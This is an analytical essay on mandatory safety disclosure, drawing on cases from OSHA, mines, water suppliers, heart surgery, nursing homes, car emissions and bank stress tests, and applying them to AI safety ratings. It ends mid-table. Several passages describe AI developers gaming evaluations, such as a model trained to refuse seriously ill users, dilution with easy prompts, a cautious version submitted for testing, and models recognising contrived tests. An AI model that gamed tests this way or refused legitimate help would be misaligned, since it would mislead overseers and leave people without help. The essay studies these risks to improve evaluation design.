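The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces American workplace-safety law, but it and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. About one inspection in 100 led to fines that large. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and the trade press. In one Georgia case, the local paper reported that a poultry plant lacked standard guardrails and used flexible cords in place of fixed wiring.

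Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied whether these releases changed the behavior of other employers nearby. A company fined $41,000 is probably no more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but it is much more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at workplaces near companies fined just above and just below the cut-off for a release. This method, regression discontinuity, works only if nobody can choose which side of the cut-off a company falls on. OSHA had not told employers about the cut-off, and the fines did not bunch on either side of it.

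An earlier version, Johnson (2017), shows how the calculation works. When a company's fine was just above the cut-off for a press release rather than just below it, inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. But OSHA often ignored its own rule, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. If the releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.45/0.26), a 73% reduction from the average of 2.36 near companies just below the cut-off.

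The effect weakened with distance. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports a reduction of about 36% within 10 kilometres and 30% within 50 kilometres. Workplaces in other industries did not improve at any distance.

The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The 2017 version estimated at least 40, but it excluded workplaces more than 5 kilometres away and those that OSHA never inspected.

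Johnson also counted the inspections that follow a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers. In the 2017 version, these inspections were 47% less common near companies just above the cut-off. The true effect was probably much smaller. The margin of error is wide, and only about a quarter of those companies got a press release because of the cut-off, so for a 47% drop, each release would have had to prevent more accidents than normally happened.

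Johnson thinks employers cleaned up more because they worried about how their workers would react than because the news made them expect an inspection. If they had mainly feared an inspection, they would probably have concentrated on the hazards in the press release, but they improved at least as much on other hazards. The releases had a large effect where unions were strong and none where unions were weak. This was true even of workplaces without a union, perhaps because their owners wanted to keep unions out.

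Business partners can also react to disclosures. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes how Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. OSHA's former head recalled company lawyers saying their clients feared a press release more than a fine. But the American Economic Association cautions that the decline of unions and local newspapers might make press releases less effective.

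OSHA published the results of its inspections but did not disclose how large a fine had to be for it to publicise the case. If employers had known the cut-off, some would probably have fought hard to get a $41,000 fine reduced to $39,000. An AI rater that publicised only the worst results could hide its threshold for the same reason, although developers could work it out after a few rounds of ratings.

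### Mine records in financial reports

One section of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American financial reform law, requires listed companies that own mines to include injuries and safety citations in their annual and quarterly financial reports. They must also notify the SEC, the stock-market regulator, when they receive an "imminent danger order" for an especially serious hazard. The Mine Safety and Health Administration already published all this information on its website.

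Since the public learned nothing new from the rule, it is a good test of whether the placement of safety information matters. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines under the rule, relative to the others. Productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the owners made real and somewhat costly changes.

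Mine operators report injuries themselves, so fewer reported injuries could just mean less reporting. But citations, which government inspectors write, fell by nearly as much. Woody notes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the study counted citations per hour of inspection, so shorter inspections can't explain the fall.

Investors seem to have noticed the filings. When a company reported an imminent danger order to the SEC, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the mine agency's website. The typical fall in the share price was also 1.4 percentage points larger, a further loss of $28 million for a company worth $2 billion. Socially responsible funds reacted especially strongly.

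Investors routinely read SEC filings, but they may not know that the mine agency's website exists, or may find its data hard to use. Similarly, investors could pay more attention to an AI developer's safety results in a financial report than in a long system card, even if the figures were identical. They won't necessarily care about every kind of harm, though. Maciá (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, examines another section of the same Act, on minerals from conflict zones, and notes that few studies have tested whether supply-chain disclosures put any pressure on companies.

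### Water reports for customers who can't switch

Almost every American water supplier is a local monopoly. Since 1999, suppliers have had to produce an annual report for their customers that lists contaminants and any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers with up to 500 customers need only provide the report on request, while larger ones must publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 customers must mail it to them, and those with at least 100,000 must also put it online.

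Bennear and Olmstead studied the rule in *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), using records from 517 Massachusetts water systems between 1990 and 2003. Their later summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, reports that large suppliers there had averaged about one violation every two years. Requiring them to mail reports reduced their violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

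For a later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2022), Baker, Bennear and Olmstead collected records from 46,900 water systems, covering 1990 to 2001. They matched suppliers above each size limit with similar ones below it and compared how their violations changed. Having to publish a report reduced suppliers' health violations by about 33%. Mailing reports or posting them online brought no consistent further reduction.

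The effect remained stable through 2001, when the data end, although Fung and colleagues had predicted in 2007 that it would fade, partly because no citizen groups were pressing suppliers about water quality. The national result disappeared in one check, when Baker and colleagues left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, so larger suppliers may account for much of the improvement.

A monopoly water supplier has no obvious reason to respond to disclosure. Customers can buy bottled water, but they drink only about 3% of the water they use at home, so the supplier would lose few sales. Bennear and Olmstead originally suspected that suppliers were responding to political pressure, since customers can complain to local officials. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from the reports, because suppliers already had to tell the state about every violation.

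The national study changed Baker and colleagues' minds about why suppliers responded. If political pressure were the cause, suppliers would probably have responded more where residents were richer, better educated or more Democratic, but the researchers found no consistent differences of this kind. They now think that preparing the reports led operators to pay more attention to violations and learn how to prevent them. This is a plausible guess, but they had no data on what operators did. They also had to use county averages to describe each supplier's customers, so they could have missed some political pressure.

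The public may not have used the reports much. The Transparency Policy Project found that the reports had improved little over the years in scope, quality or use. This makes it more plausible that the response came from inside the suppliers.

Suppliers could also reduce their violations without making the water cleaner. Under the rule on coliform bacteria at the time, a supplier that took at least 40 samples a month broke the limit if more than 5% were positive. A supplier with three positive samples out of 40 was at 7.5%. If it took 20 more and all were clean, it would be at exactly 5% and have no violation to report.

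*Sampling out* (2009), another study led by Bennear, found that some Massachusetts suppliers were taking extra samples for this reason between 1993 and 2003. The 2008 study covered the same state and almost the same years, so part of the improvement it found may have come from extra sampling. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because the records were on paper. They did check whether suppliers had controlled bacteria by adding more disinfectant, which can create chemicals that may cause cancer. They found no increase in violations for those chemicals, although such violations were already rare.

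Lead tests had a similar problem. Researchers at UMass Amherst found suspicious clusters in the lead levels that water systems reported. The clusters almost vanished after the lead contamination crisis in Flint, Michigan. By then, the federal environment agency had issued guidance against practices such as testing homes with a lower risk of lead. An AI evaluator should likewise fix the number and mix of test prompts in advance, so that a developer can't dilute a bad result by adding easy prompts.

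### Death rates for heart surgery

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published similar figures that November. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that hospitals wouldn't look worse for taking difficult cases. But doctors can see signs of illness that state databases don't include, so a surgeon who expects a patient to do worse than the adjustment allows for has a reason to refuse the operation.

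Suppose a hospital has 100 fairly healthy heart patients and 20 very ill ones, and the state can't tell them apart. Surgery kills 1% of the healthy patients and 10% of the ill ones. Without surgery, 15% of the ill ones die.

| Hospital's policy | Deaths after surgery | Deaths without surgery | Published death rate | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on all 120 patients | 3 | 0 | 2.5% | 3 |
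| Operate only on the healthy 100 | 1 | 3 | 1% | 4 |

The hospital's published death rate falls by more than half, yet one more patient dies.

Several early studies found that fewer bypass patients were dying in New York and concluded that care had improved. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues pointed out in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that these studies followed only patients who had the operation. Their own study also followed about 1.8 million elderly Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals can't easily choose these patients because a heart attack is an emergency. Dranove and colleagues compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

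The paper measures how ill patients were by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, but heart-attack patients as a whole did not. This suggests hospitals were choosing whom to operate on. In an earlier survey the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for the operation.

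Heart-attack patients became more likely to have bypass surgery, but the entire increase was among healthier patients, who benefited little. Sicker patients (those who had been in hospital during the previous year) had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open blocked arteries. The share of these sicker patients who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis but showed no clear change in the other. Hospital spending on the average heart-attack patient rose by about 4%.

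When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, as the earlier studies had, they also found that the death rate had fallen by about 1 percentage point. The published rates had improved mostly because the patients were healthier.

The report cards had one of their intended benefits. Teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a rough stand-in for good hospitals, treated a larger share of the sickest heart-attack patients. The study covers at most the first four years, and over a longer period some hospitals might have improved their surgery or stopped offering it. Dranove and colleagues therefore don't conclude that all report cards are harmful. They suggest measuring how well a hospital treats everyone with an illness, instead of everyone who has a particular operation, so that it can't improve its score by turning patients away.

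AI developers could also improve a score by avoiding difficult cases. Suppose a rater measures the share of a model's answers that contain dangerous medical advice. A developer could improve its score by training the model to refuse anyone who sounds seriously ill, but then the people who most needed help would get none. The rater could discourage this by scoring every request and counting refusals of reasonable requests as failures.

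### Nursing homes that report their own accidents

The US government rates nursing homes from one to five stars on its Care Compare website. The ratings combine inspection results with data the homes report about themselves. In *Five star ratings for sub par service*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal found strong evidence that homes were inflating the self-reported parts. An average home that earned three stars from its inspection could gain two more from its own data and appear excellent.

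Researchers can check some of the data nursing homes report because a resident with a serious injury usually goes to hospital. The hospital then files a claim with Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, and the nursing home doesn't control that claim. UChicago Medicine's *Significant underreporting in safety data found on Nursing Home Compare website* describes a study by Sanghavi that found 150,828 falls with major injuries in these claims. The homes had reported only 57.5% of them.

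A later investigation by the US health department's inspector general got almost the same result. Nursing homes had failed to report 43% of the serious falls it examined (HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed to Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*). The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report a fall.

Because of this, the fall rates mislead some families. Suppose two homes each have 100 residents and ten serious falls a year. The first reports nine falls and the second reports three. A family comparing the published rates would think the second home was three times as safe, when the only difference is that it keeps worse records or hides more falls.

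Underreporting also affects nursing homes' star ratings. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) examined bedsores as well as falls. For both, homes that reported a smaller share of cases had higher quality ratings, according to McKnight's Long-Term Care News. Some of the missing reports may be due to carelessness rather than fraud, but a home that carelessly leaves out cases still gets a better rating than one that reports them honestly.

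AI developers that publish their own test results can also leave out bad ones. Outsiders usually have nothing like a hospital bill to check the results against, because the developer keeps most of the records of what its model did. Outsiders would need independent tests or reports of real incidents to find out what was missing.

### When disclosure improves safety

The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails because people don't read the information, don't understand it or don't use it. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman agreed in a review the same year that disclosures often have little effect on readers, but said that producers may change their behavior anyway, for better or worse.

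The evidence from mines and water suppliers fits this second view. Few ordinary people study a mine's citations, and water customers can do little with the annual report. Ben-Shahar and Schneider may still be right about documents meant mainly for consumers, such as loan terms. The table compares the five rules on the features that seem to explain their results.

| Rule | Who produced the published data | Who could act on it | Easiest way to look better without being safer | Result |
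|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace press releases | Government inspectors | Workers, business partners | Contest the fine | Fewer violations, probably fewer serious accidents |
| Mine-safety records | Inspectors (citations) and mine operators (injuries) | Investors | Leave out injuries | Fewer citations and reported injuries |
| Water reports | Suppliers | Managers, perhaps voters | Take extra samples | Fewer violations, unknown effect on illness |
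| Heart-surgery death rates | States, from patients' records | Patients, insurers, employers | Refuse very ill patients | Lower published death rates, worse health for sicker patients |
| Nursing-home stars | Inspectors and the homes themselves | Residents' families | Leave out injuries | Inflated ratings |

Five rules are too few to show exactly which features matter, and the industries differ in many other ways. Still, disclosure seems to work best when someone independent checks the data, because a clean record can otherwise mean that nobody looked. Poli, Couleau and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Violations*, divide compliance with water rules into three steps: whether a supplier reports at all, whether it takes enough samples, and whether those samples show a violation. A supplier that fails at the first or second step may have no violations on record even if its water is dangerous. Government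 data can be incomplete too. Baker and colleagues used a federal database, and they cite an audit which estimated that American states had reported only 76% of health violations to it.

The published figure should also be a close measure of the harm it is supposed to reduce. Hospital deaths are about as close a measure as possible, but the heart-surgery figures still misled people because they left out patients who never had the operation. A rater has to decide whose harm to count as well as how to measure it.

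Someone has to be able to act on the disclosed information, but it doesn't have to be a customer. Workers could press their employers, and investors could sell shares in a mining company. A developer's staff or shareholders may respond more strongly to AI safety ratings than the buyers whom supporters of ratings often talk about, especially when the harm falls on strangers.

The effect of a disclosure rule on safety efforts may depend most on whether producers have an easy shortcut. The heart-surgery scheme had fairly detailed data, a serious outcome and an interested audience, but it failed mainly because turning away a patient is much easier than becoming a better surgeon.

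A regulator can make shortcuts such as underreporting more expensive. Suppose a nursing home can prevent five serious falls a year by spending $100,000 on extra staff, or $20,000 per fall. It could instead leave those falls out of its reports, which costs nothing unless somebody notices. If an auditor finds one hidden fall in ten, the fine for each one found would have to exceed $200,000 to make prevention cheaper. If the government automatically compared every report with hospital bills and found nearly all the missing falls, a fine of a little over $20,000 would be enough. Better checking can therefore replace very large penalties, which regulators may be reluctant to impose.

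Hiding the test items prevents one shortcut, but an AI developer could still submit an unusually cautious version of its model for testing and sell a different one. The rater could avoid this by buying access as an ordinary customer, much as NHTSA buys the cars it tests.

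## What happened when regulators hid or published their tests: car emissions and bank stress tests

Buying a product from a dealer doesn't help testers if every copy on sale can detect a test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could do this. The laboratory test the cars had to pass was published in second-by-second detail. US bank regulators did nearly the opposite. For years they hid most of the models they use to test the largest banks, but in September 2026 they decided to open up the process.

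### How a car could recognise its test

In a laboratory emissions test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Europe's old test lasted just under 20 minutes, covered about 11 kilometres and never varied. The American test used a different pattern, and both patterns were public.

An engine's computer can easily detect such a test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Volkswagen's software did so using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If the wheels turn for several minutes and nobody moves the steering wheel, the car is almost certainly on rollers. When the software detected a test, it ran the pollution controls in full. On the road it turned them down, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

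The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, exposed the cheat while trying to show that diesel cars could meet strict American limits in normal driving. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drive them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. After the engineers published their results in 2014, California's regulators ran their own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and issued a software update that didn't solve the problem. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after the regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

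Keeping the speed pattern secret would have removed one of the software's clues, but the software could still have detected that the steering wheel wasn't moving. Similarly, using new questions isn't enough to hide that an AI test is contrived.

### The gap between official and real fuel use

Carmakers could also get flattering results without special software. Europe's rules let them test an unusually light version of the car, pump up its tyres, fully charge its battery beforehand and declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the one measured. Carmakers chose and paid the testing laboratory.

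The ICCT compared official figures with records of how much fuel drivers actually used. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) reports that real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figure by about 9% for new cars in 2001 and 42% in 2015. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2019) used data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries and put the gap at 39% in 2017, almost the same as the year before.

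Official average CO2 emissions from new European cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to about 120 in 2015. Adding the ICCT's estimates of the gap between official and real-world emissions gives about 185 grams in 2001 and 170 in 2015. Real emissions thus fell by only about 15 grams, compared with about 50 in the official figures.

Loose rules explain only part of the gap. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* estimates that margins in the certification procedure contribute between 10% and 20%, and says that driving style, traffic and the car's configuration also matter a great deal. But driving probably didn't worsen enough after 2001 to explain how far real emissions diverged from official ones. The gap more than doubled between 2009 and 2015, when the EU was introducing carbon dioxide targets that carmakers had to meet on the laboratory test.

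In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, the economists Reynaert and Sallee (2021) treat the growing gap as gaming and examine who gained from it. In a summary of the same title for the Cato Institute, they estimate that about 65% of the improvement in fuel economy since the policy began was false. The missing carbon savings were worth about $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014.

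Reynaert and Sallee find that gaming left car buyers better off overall in most of their simulations, even though buyers paid for more fuel than the label led them to expect. This is because gaming is cheaper than better engines, and carmakers passed on part of the saving. Suppose a real improvement adds €1,000 to the price of a car and saves its owner €600 in fuel. If the carmaker instead games the test for €100 and charges €900 less than it would for the improved car, the buyer loses the €600 in fuel savings but is still €300 better off, while the car's emissions do not fall.

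An AI developer's customers may likewise have no reason to object to gaming that lowers their prices, if the harm falls on strangers.

### What road tests changed

Europe responded in two ways. For pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, it added a test on real roads. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to carry portable instruments on a trip through towns, countryside and motorways. The rules set ranges for conditions such as temperature and speed, but traffic and the choice of route make every trip different. An AI evaluation of this kind would have a published design and unpredictable test items. The rules at first let diesels emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later about 1.5 times. Diesels approved under the new rules emit much less on the road than the previous generation.

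For fuel use and carbon dioxide, Europe mainly replaced the old laboratory test with a more realistic one. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reports that ICCT researchers expected this to halve the gap between official and real-world figures, but warned of new loopholes and also wanted a limit on real-world emissions. Both the forecast and the warning seem to have been right. In 2024 the European Commission reported, using data from fuel meters built into new cars, that petrol and diesel models used about 20% more fuel than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times the official amount of carbon dioxide, largely because the test procedure assumed that people would charge them far more often than they do.

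The American experience shows that regulators can publish a test and still get fairly honest results. Uwe Tietge of the ICCT points out in Brave New Europe's *ICCT* that the US has long made independent checks on cars already in use, and that its gap between official and real-world fuel consumption grew much more slowly than Europe's. US fuel labels also include a correction for real driving, so the comparison isn't quite fair to Europe. And the checks missed Volkswagen's diesels for years, because officials mostly repeated the laboratory test, which the cars could recognise.

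### How the bank stress tests work

A bank stress test estimates whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Michael Barr recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that the US first used one in 2009 to restore confidence in its banks. Barr worked at the Treasury then and is now a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, which runs the tests.

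Each year the Fed describes a hypothetical recession using 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices. Its models estimate how much each large bank would lose on its loans and investments. The Fed publishes the scenario before the test and each bank's results afterwards, but until 2019 it described the models only in broad terms. It then published some equations and key variables, and showed how the models would treat some hypothetical loan portfolios, but banks still couldn't calculate their own results exactly. An AI tester with the same policy would publish its questions and scores but hide most of its grading program.

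A bad result is expensive for a bank because, since 2020, the test has helped determine how much capital it must hold. Capital is money from shareholders that can absorb losses, and the Fed measures it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. If a bank's capital would fall from 13% to 10% in the test's imaginary recession, the Fed adds a year of planned dividends (say 0.5 points) to the 3-point drop and requires an extra cushion of 3.5%. Banks would usually rather lend that money or return it to shareholders.

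### A model of secret and published tests

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) analyzes when a regulator should show banks the model it uses to test them. In the paper, a bank chooses between a safe investment and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky investment would do in a crisis, but the regulator has only its model's imperfect estimate. The bank always prefers the risky investment, while society gains only if that investment is good enough. The bank passes if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark. If it fails, it must switch to the safe investment and bear a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

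If *p* is the chance of passing, *u* the bank's gain from the investment and *c* the cost of failing, the bank invests when

*pu* ≥ (1 − *p*)*c*.

Once the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank knows whether each investment will pass the test. It can then game the test by making every investment that will pass, including those it privately knows to be bad. If the regulator hides its estimate, the bank has to rely on its own information. A bad investment will probably fail the test, so the bank has a reason to avoid it. But a good investment might fail too, because the regulator's model makes mistakes, and a bank that is very afraid of failing will turn down some good investments.

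In a hypothetical example, a bank can choose among 100 good investments worth $4 million each to society, 100 middling ones worth $3 million each, and 100 bad ones that cost society $8 million each. The regulator's model would pass 90 of the good ones, 60 of the middling ones, and 20 of the bad ones. The bank gains $1 million from each investment that passes.

If the bank can see the model, it makes exactly those 170 investments, and society gains $380 million. If the model is secret and each failure costs a cautious bank $4 million, the bank avoids a middling investment, which offers a 60% chance of gaining $1 million and a 40% chance of losing $4 million. For a reckless bank, a failure costs only $0.2 million, so even the bad investments are worth trying.

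| Bank | Regulator's policy | What the bank invests in | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Published model | Whatever will pass | $380 million |
| Cautious | Secret model | Good | $360 million |
| Cautious | Secret model, easier test (passes 98 good, 85 middling, 40 bad) | Good and middling | $647 million |
| Reckless | Secret model | Everything | $380 million |
| Reckless | Secret model, harder test (passes 70 good, 40 middling, 10 bad) | Good and middling | $400 million |
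| Reckless | Original test, with the highest scores revealed in advance | Good and middling, plus 10 bad | $460 million |

The cautious bank needs an easier test and complete secrecy. It still avoids the bad investments, because 60 out of 100 would fail, but it is no longer deterred from making the middling ones. Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, hiding the whole model is always better than revealing all of it.

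The last row shows their more surprising result. The regulator promises to tell the bank which investments get especially high scores. In the example, these are 70 good, 40 middling and 10 bad investments, and the bank makes all of them. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the two economists' plain summary, calls this a green light. If the regulator says nothing about an investment, the bank learns that the investment didn't score especially high. Only 10 of the other 90 bad investments would pass, so even the reckless bank avoids all 90. The regulator lets 10 bad investments through, but doesn't have to make the test so hard that many good ones fail too.

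Partial disclosure therefore works better with a fairly hard test, for banks that don't much mind failing. An easy test works better with no disclosure, and suits banks that are afraid to fail. If a regulator must use one pass mark for banks that differ greatly, no mark may suit them all, and publishing the model can be better.

The two economists also warn that if the regulator shows how its model treats a few sample portfolios, many banks may copy those portfolios because they know the result in advance. Those banks would then all lose money in the same crisis. An AI tester that publishes sample questions has a similar problem if several developers train on them.

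The model is purely theoretical. It assumes that banks know their own risks better than the regulator does, but in 2008 many banks did not know their risks well.

### The dispute over publishing the Fed's models

In December 2024 the Fed said it would revise its stress tests, and banking groups sued it the same month. According to CryptoRank's *Fed rolls back bank stress tests*, the plaintiffs included the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce. They argued that the tests lacked transparency and were unlawful.

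In October 2025, the Fed's staff set out a detailed plan in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The Fed would publish the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress test models, explain their weaknesses and invite public comment on important changes. It would also publish each year's scenario in draft around October 15. The test would use banks' accounts from September 30 instead of December 31, with the useful side effect that banks couldn't rearrange those accounts after seeing the draft.

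Aiken and colleagues expected outside experts to find ways to improve the Fed's models. They also expected banks to plan better once they could predict their results. Investors could judge each bank's risks more accurately. The staff accepted that banks might come to rely too much on the Fed's models, and that public comment could delay changes while risks built up in areas the test treats lightly.

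Barr thought these drawbacks were much too great. FindKnowDo's summary of one of his speeches, *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*, quotes him comparing full disclosure to "handing out ... the test in advance". *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) gives ten objections, several of them about gaming. Banks could move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, or buy temporary protection against losses and drop it in a real crisis. He complained that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

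Barr was at least as worried that the models would stagnate. Banks invent new products, and the Fed has to adjust its models to keep up. If every important change needs public comment, banks will object to whatever raises their capital requirements and keep quiet about mistakes in their favour, so the test may get easier every year. He also noted that the Fed can't take back a model once it has published it.

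Barr's largest estimate concerns the changes to the models rather than their publication. The proposal did both, and he calculated that three of the new models would have made banks' capital after the imaginary recession look about $115 billion higher. The staff expected a fourth model, of banks' income, to offset most of this. Barr doubted the offset would last because that model relies on the industry's own estimates. Even if he is right, a regulator could weaken a secret model in the same way, and outsiders would find it harder to notice.

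Randall Guynn, a partner at Davis Polk, a law firm that advises large banks, had made the case for openness six years earlier in *A Case for Full Model, Scenario and Results Transparency* (Guynn, 2019). He says much of what people call gaming is "indistinguishable from compliance". Drivers who travel at 74.9 when the speed limit is 75 are obeying the law. For real manipulation, such as buying protection for a single day, he would have the Fed write a specific rule and punish banks that break it.

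This is a good answer to temporary tricks, because supervisors can compare a bank's accounts before and after the test date. It is much weaker against the gaming in Leitner and Williams's model, where a bank buys assets whose risk the Fed underestimates. Buying such assets is ordinary business, and the Fed could prove otherwise only if it knew the true risk, in which case it could correct its own model. The speed limit comparison is also generous, because a driver who obeys the limit is going slower, whereas a bank can pass the stress test without being any safer.

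Guynn replies that a sensible bank won't buy assets that are too risky by its own model, whatever the Fed's model shows. That depends on whether the bank bears its own losses. Leitner and Williams assume it doesn't bear all of them, which is the usual reason for regulating banks.

The closest historical evidence is the stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large American mortgage companies that the government had to take over in 2008. Their regulator had to publish its model and scenarios and invite comment on them. Guynn cites a study that found this process so slow and costly that the regulator didn't keep the model or its data up to date, and the test gave no useful warning. Guynn blames a weak regulator rather than the requirement to publish. This is only one case, but it supports Barr's fear of stagnation more than his fear of gaming.

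In February 2026, the Fed kept banks' capital cushions unchanged until 2027 so that it could first receive public comments on its models. Barr thought he could already see the stagnation in this decision, and he objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) that the Fed was freezing the requirements at outdated levels. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the banks' total capital fell less in that June's test than at any time since 2020. This is weak evidence about the effects of disclosure, because the Fed had also changed some of its models, and Barr had described the proposed scenario as mild compared with earlier ones.

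On September 30, 2026, the Fed's board voted 6–1, with Barr dissenting, to finalise the changes (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed must now seek public comment every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market crashes each year instead of one, and the worse result will count (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026, *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı*). A bank that has protected itself against one crash may still do badly in the other.

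From 2028 the Fed will also base each bank's cushion on the average of its last two results. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their total. Averaging alone could halve the swings. If a bank's results call for cushions of 3%, 3% and 5% in successive years, the average rises only from 3% to 4% in the last year. Averaging removes some random error, but it also gives a bank that has become riskier an extra year before its cushion rises by the full amount.

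Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, would stop using the test to set capital requirements. 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Appel would use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Orrick's *Fed’s Barr calls for preserving ‘dynamism’ and ‘credibility’ in bank stress testing* (2025) reports that Barr has also suggested separating the test from capital requirements. Banks would have much less reason to game a test that didn't cost them money, but they would also have less reason to become safer because of it unless supervisors acted on what they found.

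### Bank ratings that stay secret

American supervisors also give every bank a rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, cash and exposure to market changes. The bank's directors and senior managers learn the rating, but the law forbids them to publish it. The arrangement would be similar if AI developers showed their results only to a regulator.

Secrecy is meant to encourage frankness, as with private reviews of AI developers, and to prevent panics. If depositors hear that their bank is rated 4, they may all withdraw their money at once, which could destroy a bank that might have recovered. Guynn accepts both reasons in principle but endorses a colleague's argument that supervisors now classify far too much as confidential, mainly to protect themselves from criticism.

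The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 gives critics some support. The Fed's own review, which Barr led, found that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned this only after the bank collapsed. If supervisors had published the warnings a year earlier, managers might have felt forced to fix the problems, or depositors might have fled sooner.

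The risk of panic is a weaker reason to hide AI safety ratings than to hide bank stress test results. A depositor may lose money if others withdraw theirs first, but a company using an AI model doesn't lose access when other customers leave.

### What applies to AI developers

The emissions record suggests that an AI tester should focus less on hiding its procedure and more on checking how the product behaves in ordinary use. A tester who buys access as an ordinary customer sees only how the model answers the tester's own requests. To get the equivalent of a car's fuel meter, the tester would need the developer to count certain kinds of failure in real conversations and let someone check the count.

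The lessons from banking are harder to transfer, because the Fed has powers that most AI testers lack. Large banks must hand over their data and can't withdraw from the test, and a poor result automatically raises the capital they must hold. In Leitner and Williams's model, secrecy works best when the tester can adjust the pass mark and failure is costly. If a voluntary AI rating body sets a harsh secret test, developers may stop taking part. A bad grade would also hurt some developers much more than others, and publishing the grading model can be better in that situation.

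An AI developer may also know less about its product than a bank knows about its loans. A bank that fears a secret test can drop the investments it privately thinks are bad, but a developer can't remove a dangerous behaviour it hasn't discovered.

It is too early to measure any effect of the Fed's new rule. The first test under the newly settled models is due in 2027, and averaging begins a year later. The clearest sign of gaming would be banks shifting into the kinds of loans that the published models treat more leniently than the banks' own models do. The Fed already collects detailed data on banks' loans, so researchers with access should be able to look for such a shift within a few years. They may have to wait for the next recession to find out whether the banks are any less safe.

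## Do AI developers and their customers respond to published safety scores?

Carmakers improved their cars after new crash tests partly because good ratings sold more cars. A published AI safety score could work the same way, but only if it influences people whose decisions matter to the developer. Two scorecards have graded AI companies long enough to show changes, and a third began publishing scores for individual models in December 2026. So far, developers have responded most clearly by changing what they publish. There is much less evidence that scores have changed their models or won or lost them customers.

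### Stanford's transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford, gives AI developers up to 100 points for what they disclose, such as how much computing power they used or what they pay people to prepare training data. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the index's founders hoped the comparison would motivate companies to become more open. The index has appeared three times.

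| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
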